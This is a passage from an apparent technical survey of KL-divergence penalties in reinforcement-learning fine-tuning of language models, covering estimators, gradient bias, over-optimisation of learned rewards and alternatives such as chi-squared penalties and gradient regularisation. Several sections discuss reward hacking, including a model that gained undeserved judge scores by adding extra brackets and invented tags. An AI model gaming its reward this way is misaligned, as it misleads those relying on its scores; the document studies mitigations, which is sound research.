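A penalty towards the old policy has a centre that moves with every batch, while the reference stays where it is. The difference shows up when the objective includes both. Suppose each ideal step has strength η relative to the old policy and also pays β for divergence from the reference. If the old policy is the reference times exp(c × R), the new one has the same form, with c replaced by

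(c + η) / (1 + ηβ)

Without a reference penalty, c grows by η at every step, whereas with one it converges to 1/β. The table gives B's probability with η = 1.

| Steps | No reference penalty | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.760 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.754 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.760 |

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* considers an intermediate arrangement, in which each round trains the policy to the optimum, which then becomes the reference for the next round. The exponents add across rounds, so m rounds at a fixed β reach the same policy as one round at β/m. Updating the reference this way means the penalty slows the policy's movement away from the starting model but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

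### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are several ways to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Write r for the reference policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the current policy's. The three usual estimators, which Schulman described in a blog post, are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ × (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

If the toy policy has moved from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the true divergence is 0.0239.

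| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.182 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.0239 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.0249 | 0.014 |
| k3 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.0239 | 0.012 |

k1 is correct on average but so noisy that single samples are often negative. k3 adds r − 1, which averages to zero because the reference's probabilities sum to 1. This removes most of the noise, and k3 is never negative. k2 is also never negative, but its average is slightly off. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used k1, while DeepSeekMath, the model for which DeepSeek developed GRPO, used k3.

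A program can also average over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives estimators of this type for the divergence and its gradient. These estimators remove the noise from sampling the token, but not from sampling the text before it.

### In the reward or in the loss

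Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of its value doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. For any estimator k, the average is Σ π(y) × k(y). Both factors depend on the parameters, so the gradient has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇log π]

The first part accounts for how k changes for a given sample, and the second for how the samples themselves change. There are two common ways to include the penalty, and each gives only one of these parts:

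- In the reward, the program subtracts β × k from the reward as a plain number. The policy gradient then includes the second part.
- In the loss, the program adds β × k to the loss and differentiates it automatically. This gives only the first part.

For k1, ∇k is ∇log π, because the reference doesn't depend on the parameters. Its average is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient, so the whole gradient is in the second part. k1 therefore gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward. In the loss, it only adds noise that averages to zero, so there is no penalty whatever the value of β.

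Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the other cases. Using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. For k3 in the loss, ∇k3 = (1 − r) × ∇log π. The ∇log π term averages to zero under the current policy, and weighting by r converts the average of the remaining term into one over the reference policy. The result is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has the two policies swapped. Using k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of this swapped divergence.

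The next table shows why this last combination is dangerous. The toy policy has moved to (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), so C is now a hundred times rarer than in the reference. The table gives the average push on each logit for β = 1, and a working penalty should raise C's logit.

| Estimator and placement | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | +0.066 | −0.070 | +0.005 |
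| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0 | −0.099 | +0.099 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.066 | +0.029 | −0.094 |

With k3 in the reward, C gets a large penalty because its probability has changed a lot, and that penalty causes the policy gradient to lower C's probability further. k1 avoids this problem because it is negative for responses that have become rarer, so subtracting it increases their reward.

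k3 in the loss pushes C in the right direction, and about 21 times as hard as the correct gradient does. But almost all of that push comes from the one sample in a thousand that is C, with a weight of 99. DeepSeek noticed this problem in practice. *DeepSeek-V3.2* blames these unbounded weights for noisy updates that degrade the samples and destabilise training.

DeepSeek fixes this by multiplying k3 by the probability ratio between the current and old policies before differentiating. This changes the result even for fresh samples, where the ratio is 1, because the ratio's gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the missing second part. The terms with r then cancel, and the weight on ∇log π becomes the ratio times −log r. For C, the size of this weight falls from 99 to 4.6.

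### What single-token penalties leave out

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the trained policy's own responses. Suppose one possible first token leads to text on which the two models agree, and another leads to text on which they differ strongly. Training with the full gradient of the penalty makes the latter token less likely. A penalty computed separately at each position doesn't have this effect, because it treats the preceding text as given. Tang and Munos show that such losses give at best part of the gradient, and DeepSeek's correction has the same limitation.

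To include the rest, the weight on each token has to be the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. Putting k1 in the reward does this, since a policy gradient already credits each token with the rewards that follow. PPO systems subtract k1 from the reward at each token, and RLOO subtracts the sum of k1 over the whole response.

Including the KL penalty in the reward is risky with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small penalty. Suppose four correct responses each earn a reward of 1, and their summed log-ratios to the reference model are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 0.001, their penalised rewards are 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996. After normalisation, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as they would be with β = 1. Lambert notes that putting the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, keeps it from interacting with the advantages.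 However, the division then changes the penalty's relative strength, because it rescales the rewards but not the penalty.

### Does the biased gradient matter in practice?

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a problem with 100 possible actions. Minimising k1 as a loss made the divergence grow, as random drift would. When they added a reward and used k3 in the loss, the policy converged to the optimum for the swapped divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for the same divergence from the reference, while k1 in the loss gave less.

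They suggest that the order of the two policies doesn't matter much while the policies are close. It did matter in a second experiment, where an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. The correct gradient did reduce it, and did so faster when it took later tokens into account.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 problems, with fresh samples, RLOO advantages and five responses per prompt. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

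| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable in most settings |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | complete or partial collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | swapped divergence at each token | stable, with lower final scores |

The collapse with k3 in the reward is what we would expect from the toy example. The results with k1 in the loss are less consistent. Its noise grows with β, so a larger β should make training less stable, but the Llama model was unstable at 0.05 and stable only at 0.1. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the Qwen model was stable at 0.1. Some of the pattern is probably due to chance, but there is no reason to add k1 to the loss anyway.

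k3 in the loss is GRPO's choice, so its comparison with k1 in the reward has the most practical importance. With β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher on both models. On two sets of mathematics problems, the average relative improvement was 6.2% for Qwen and 15.9% for Llama. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of training, it was 19.1% and 3.7%. The gain was therefore mostly outside the training domain for one model and mostly inside it for the other, so there is no consistent sign that the correct gradient helps generalisation in particular.

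Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. In a further test supporting this, they put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient. At β = 0.1, this also beat k3 in the loss alone. But they compared the methods at equal β, which need not make the penalties equally strong. Both methods scored higher at lower β. The run with k3 in the loss also stayed closer to the reference, measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π), and kept more entropy, so it may have scored lower only because its penalty was effectively stronger. Tang and Munos compared the methods at equal divergence and found almost no difference.

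*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 in the loss caused severe gradient spikes in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. k1 failed to constrain the policy, but k2 was stable. The method computes one ratio for the whole response. This ratio can be extremely large, and k3 contains it directly, while k2 contains only its logarithm. Shah and colleagues applied k3 token by token, which probably explains why they saw no spikes.

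### The penalty with stale samples

None of these combinations has the correct gradient when the samples come from an older policy. Shah and colleagues therefore tested them in an asynchronous system. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the Countdown puzzle for up to 350 steps with Dr. GRPO and a β of only 0.005. They used asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which set how far generation may lag behind training.

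Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a level of 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on all the final tests.

A plausible reason is that the penalty keeps both the current policy and the older one that generated the samples near the starting model, and so near each other, which limits the error from stale samples. This remedy is indirect, because the penalty also restrains changes unrelated to staleness. The correction methods described earlier act directly on the gap between the two policies.

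With fresh samples, a KL penalty does not always help. When Shah and colleagues trained the same 4B model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best. In the earlier Countdown runs with one update per batch, a weak penalty did not prevent collapse.

### Typical values of β

Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a typical range for β in PPO with learned reward models. Values for reasoning tasks are usually lower. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 0.001, with k3 in the loss, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses 0.001 for school mathematics. Some systems instead adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this common practice, which goes back to Ziegler and colleagues.

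Longer responses are one reason to choose a lower β. If a policy drifts by 0.001 per token, the divergence is 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 10 for one of 10,000. At β = 0.1, the longer response incurs a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer. As shown above, always solving a problem that the reference solves 1% of the time requires a divergence of only 4.6. Most of the penalty on a long response can therefore come from small changes in wording that don't affect the reward.

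### Who keeps the penalty and who drops it

Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common as developers moved from learned reward models to checkable answers, and that many reasoning projects turn them off. *DAPO*, an influential example, dropped the penalty to let the model explore further and to save memory, according to Shah and colleagues. Lambert puts the reference copy of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14 GB. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run every response through that copy.

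Later work often follows this example. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the penalised objective and then sets β to 0, citing recent practice. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while reasoning, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. Shah and colleagues found that Prime-RL, an open-source training library, seems to have removed its KL loss.

Other projects keep the penalty in some form. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, describes one method that subtracts the penalty from the reward and another that adds k2. DeepSeek still used a penalty in V3.2 at the end of 2025, but varied its strength by domain. DeepSeek reports, without giving numbers, that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. V3.2's training mixed reasoning and agent tasks with general tasks scored by a reward model, so a single penalty strength would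 have had to suit very different rewards.

Some evidence for KL penalties is about penalising divergence from the policy that generated the batch, not from the starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO collapsed without such a penalty when the only reward came at the end of an episode. Those experiments trained small models from scratch, so they had no starting model worth preserving. They support using a trust region, but they aren't evidence for keeping a model near its starting point.

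### How close training stays without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that training on a model's own samples keeps it closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does, even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, both with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO without a KL penalty, using dozens of different settings for each method. They then measured how much each trained model had forgotten, using six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

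As the models trained with GRPO improved on the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in scores on the old benchmarks.

The amount of forgetting depended mainly on the divergence between the starting and final models, measured on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this most closely with a small image classifier trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. A quadratic curve in KL(start ‖ final) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL(final ‖ start), the order used in the usual penalty, explained 93%, and the size of the parameter change explained at most 58%. For the language models,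 KL(start ‖ final) explained 71%. Lambert cites the 96% without mentioning that it comes from the classifier.

Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends on the training data rather than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original predictions, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning. They also compared four methods on the chemistry questions and found that fresh samples made the difference, not negative examples. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

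This is because a model can only reinforce responses it already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. As β goes to zero, the optimum of the penalised objective approaches this same policy.

The proof treats training as a series of ideal projections, but ordinary gradient steps aren't projections. If A and B are both correct in the toy example, the closest always-correct policy is (0.667, 0.333, 0), with A still twice as likely as B. Very small steps along the exact gradient make A about four times as likely as B by the time C's probability has fallen to 1%, and the ratio keeps growing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the loss of diversity that other researchers observe.

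Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models of one size and a 7-billion-parameter robot model. They say they did not study frontier-scale models or reinforcement learning on stale samples. Their result is also only that reinforcement learning stays closer to the reference than supervised fine-tuning does. A long run on fresh samples can still drift far from the reference, as the Countdown runs without a penalty did.

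## Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward

A reward model learns from responses that the starting model wrote, so its scores should be most reliable near that model. This is the main argument for a KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model. Testing whether the penalty protects true reward is expensive, because people would have to judge responses at every stage of many training runs.

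Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a model in place of the people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score, which they call the gold score, as the truth. They used this model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

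They used PPO and a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes the distribution of responses without changing the model's parameters. The new distribution's KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### The two curves and their peaks

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the divergence grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's score is 0, these formulas fit the gold score R:

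- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy (this β is not the KL coefficient). For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / (2β)

where the score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β × log d − β, which is zero at

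d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the score is β × exp(α/β − 1). Beyond the peak, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell as the proxy got larger. If α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best score from 1.36 to 1.79.

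The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The other formula can't hold near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

PPO needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

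The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors favour bad responses. For example, longer answers might be better among the training responses, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any of them, even when the extra length makes them worse. Random error would only make the true reward grow more slowly than the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. If a response's proxy score is 2 above average, its expected true reward is 1 above average, and noise accounts for the other half of the difference.

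### What the KL penalty changed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also trained with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, so its effect on true reward was like that of early stopping. The idealised calculation in the previous section suggests the same result.

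The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which makes sense because the optimum of the penalised objective is the policy with the highest proxy score for its divergence. But the higher proxy score brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They add that PPO already discourages movement away from the recent policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting model. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they don't know why. One possible reason is that an explicit penalty changes which policy is best, favouring those that get the most proxy reward per unit of divergence, while limiting the policy's movement on each batch mainly changes the speed of training. Their experiments don't test this.

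### A small divergence is not always safe

The toy example from the first section gives a curve with the same shape. Only B is correct, but a faulty judge scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the optimal policy for several strengths of KL penalty.

| β | Best policy (A, B, C) | KL from start | Judge's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
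| 2 | 0.439, 0.362, 0.199 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.12 | 0.310, 0.380, 0.310 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.072, 0.268, 0.660 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

No value of β gives a true reward above 0.38. With an accurate judge, β = 0.5 gave 0.76.

A policy that always produces a rare exploit also diverges as little from the reference model as one that always produces an equally rare correct answer. If the reference model produces the exploit once in a thousand responses, the divergence is 6.9. Even at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.35, so if the exploit's reward is 1, the policy still scores higher than any policy with a penalised reward below 0.65.

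### Errors with heavy tails

The divergence can be far smaller if the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso study heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that for such a reward, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

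The proof raises the combined probability of all responses with a reward above some threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Their average reward exceeds t, so this adds at least about c to the policy's average reward. As t grows, the policy changes fewer of its responses. Whether the divergence also shrinks depends on the tail of the reward distribution.

The next table uses c = 10 and two possible tails. With the heavy tail, a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (for t above 1). With the light tail, the probability is exp(−t).

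| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row. In the last row, 99.999% of responses still come from the starting model's usual behaviour, so true reward hardly changes if the extreme scores are errors. With the light tail, the average rises by 10, but the divergence stays near 10.

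The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the last row, the program would have to discover responses with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. Bounding the reward also prevents the problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.0003 therefore allows a gain of at most about 0.012.

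They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly normally distributed for random text on the smaller model and for chat-model responses on the larger one. Random text on the larger model gave ambiguous results. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,340. If a policy produced this sequence 1% of the time, the average score would rise by only about 0.02, and the divergence from the chat model would be 13.4.

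But light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. They suspect that errors and quality are related in practice, because the gold scores at OpenAI fell even though reward models appear light-tailed.

In their example of such a relationship, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores every response correctly except those within 1 of the average, where it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But very high scores nearly always come from responses near the average with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores can't raise average quality very far. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0,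 but it should be 1, because the best of these responses need the smallest errors to score highly. This example explains how quality can plateau, but for it to fall, the most overrated responses must be bad ones, like C in the toy example.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence increases only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

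χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gives that response with a probability of one in a million, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 13.8 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 999,999.

The optimal policy changes accordingly. If we subtract (β/2) × χ² from the expected reward, setting the derivative to zero gives

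π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (R(y) − λ) / β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio to the reference now grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. In the toy example with the faulty judge, β = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The true reward is 0.6, the highest for any β, whereas the KL penalty never got above 0.38. The chi-squared penalty does better here because the response that the judge overrates is rare.

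Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply this idea to training on a fixed set of preferences. They start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the KL-penalised optimum so that β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) serves as the reward, and then trains the policy to give preferred responses a higher value than rejected ones. Huang and colleagues cite several experiments in which DPO-type methods still over-optimised, making the model worse as it moved away from the reference.

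Their explanation is a shortage of data. If the reference model writes a response once in a million times, a dataset of 100,000 pairs probably doesn't contain it, and any score for it is a guess. The number of examples needed to judge a policy π reliably grows with

E_π[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

so a chi-squared penalty is large where the data say little. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log ρ in DPO's loss with ρ + log ρ, where ρ is the ratio to the reference. It also limits the difference between the two responses' values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL optimum can make a response up to about 22,000 times more likely. With the χPO penalty the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

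χPO provably competes with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee needs data that cover every candidate policy. The proof assumes that a logistic formula describes people's preferences, that rewards are bounded, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The error bound contains a factor of exp(2 × R_max), where R_max is the highest possible reward, so the bound is weak when R_max is large. An equally strong guarantee is provably impossible for preferences that no reward function can describe.

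### A bound from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared divergence from a different assumption. They require only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r on responses from the starting policy. Their bound has a short derivation for complete responses. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Then

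P = r × T + √(1 − r²) × W

where W is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward, also with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of W under a new policy is at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Averaging the equation over the new policy and rearranging gives

E_π[T] ≥ (1/r) × (E_π[P] − √((1 − r²) × χ²(π ‖ π_ref)))

For the faulty judge, the correlation r is 0.49. The policy (0, 0.6, 0.4) has a chi-squared divergence of 1.8, so the bound guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.16. The actual rise is 0.30. If the judge had overrated A instead, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the correlation would be negative and the bound would not apply. Both penalties would then lower B's probability from the start.

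Laidlaw and colleagues say a policy is reward hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the starting policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition. A policy can therefore be well past the peak of OpenAI's curves without counting as reward hacking.

In their language-model experiment, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Both penalties were clearly better than none, but the difference between them may be chance, since the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27.

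Laidlaw and colleagues found larger effects in simulators, where a small change in actions can lead to very different situations later. In an insulin-dosing task, limiting the change in actions didn't improve on the starting policy, but limiting the change in the patient's states did. The two limits are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but the researchers expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

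In practice, a chi-squared penalty on whole responses would punish a slight change of style throughout a long response far more severely than a switch to a short exploit that the reference produces once in a thousand responses. The toy example does not show this problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens whose odds shift from 50–50 to 55–45, the KL divergence is 5, but the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000. Estimating the chi-squared divergence from samples would also be very noisy, because a few responses with enormous ratios dominate the average.

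### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer training towards policies for which the proxy is accurate, wherever they are. Their objective is

J(θ) − (γ/2) × ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty on the gradient's squared length.

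The exact gradient of this penalty needs second derivatives, so the program estimates it from two ordinary gradients. It computes g₁ at the current parameters, moves the parameters a small distance to θ − ε × g₁, computes g₂ there, returns to θ and updates with

g₁ + (γ/ε) × (g₂ − g₁)

The correction slows the climb where the slope gets steeper uphill, because g₂ is then shorter than g₁, and speeds it up where the slope levels off. Training therefore slows at the foot of a steep peak. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so g₁ cancelled and the update used only g₂.

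The argument for keeping the gradient small is that it favours flat maxima, where changing the parameters slightly hardly changes the reward. At a flat maximum, similar responses should also get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward changes smoothly, a proxy that scores two nearly identical responses very differently must be wrong about that pair.

This theory fits language models poorly. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and a true reward that changes gradually between similar responses, but changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between responses is hard to define and that a wrong maximum might be flat. In the toy example, the gradient is zero both for a policy that always answers C and for one that always answers B, so the penalty can affect which one training approaches but doesn't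 favour either once training has reached it.

The experiments are more persuasive. On a summarisation task that used a separate reward model as the true reward, strong regularisation made the proxy reward more accurate on the policy's responses than it had been at the start of training. KL penalties and reference resets did not have this effect.

They also trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preferences and later judged the trained models' answers against fixed reference answers. The table gives win rates as percentages.

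| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Repeating the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, with a new reward model each time, gave three comparisons. Gradient regularisation outperformed the KL penalty in all three, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets performed best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

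The method's success may depend on details of the implementation. The program reuses the same responses for both gradients, although g₂ should strictly come from new ones. In a test on the summarisation task with one run per setting, the best score was 58.4% when reusing responses and 53.0% when sampling new ones. Sampling new responses may do worse because it adds noise. Perturbing every parameter, instead of leaving out the input and output layers, also lowered the best score, to 53.6%. The extra gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

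### Resetting the reference model

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one at intervals, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. Ackermann and colleagues usually reset every 200 steps. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The next table gives the percentage of summaries that this model scored higher than the reference summary.

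| Model | Before training | DPO | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped three of the four models by 8 to 16 points. Resetting the reference in DPO made little difference.

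As the previous section explained, several rounds at one β lead, in the ideal case, to the same policy as a single round with a proportionally smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. At the same divergence, no fixed β gave as high a true reward as resets did. Lowering β on a matching schedule helped, but less than resets did.

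This differs from the OpenAI result, where changing the KL penalty only moved the policy along one curve. Here, two training methods reached about the same proxy reward but different true rewards, so the way a policy is trained can matter. The reason is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long phases between resets let training settle in flat regions, and they found that gradient length, sensitivity to parameter changes and proxy error all fell together within each phase. But this could have happened simply because the policy was settling down. They also put the KL penalty in the loss. If their program used k3, as GRPO usually does, the penalty's gradient belongs to a different divergence, and the ideal calculation wouldn't apply exactly even if flatness had no effect.

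### The same penalty with a rule and with a judge

The clearest evidence that a penalty's value depends on the reward comes from the same paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, once with a rule that checked the final answer and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives true accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs for the smaller model.

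| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the judge's scores for the 0.5B model rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented tags. For the 1.5B model, training against the judge without the penalty was far worse than not training, and adding the penalty prevented most of the damage. When the reward came from the rule instead, there was much less to exploit, so the penalty mainly restricted learning.

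The two largest effects of the KL penalty come from models of different sizes. With the rule, the penalty made the 0.5B model lose 8 points and the 1.5B model lose only 0.5. With the judge, the 0.5B model gained 3.5 points and the 1.5B model gained 54. The 1.5B results also have no error ranges. Ackermann and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05, which is 50 times a common value for reasoning, and did not tune it for these tasks. A weaker penalty might have caused a smaller drop with the rule.

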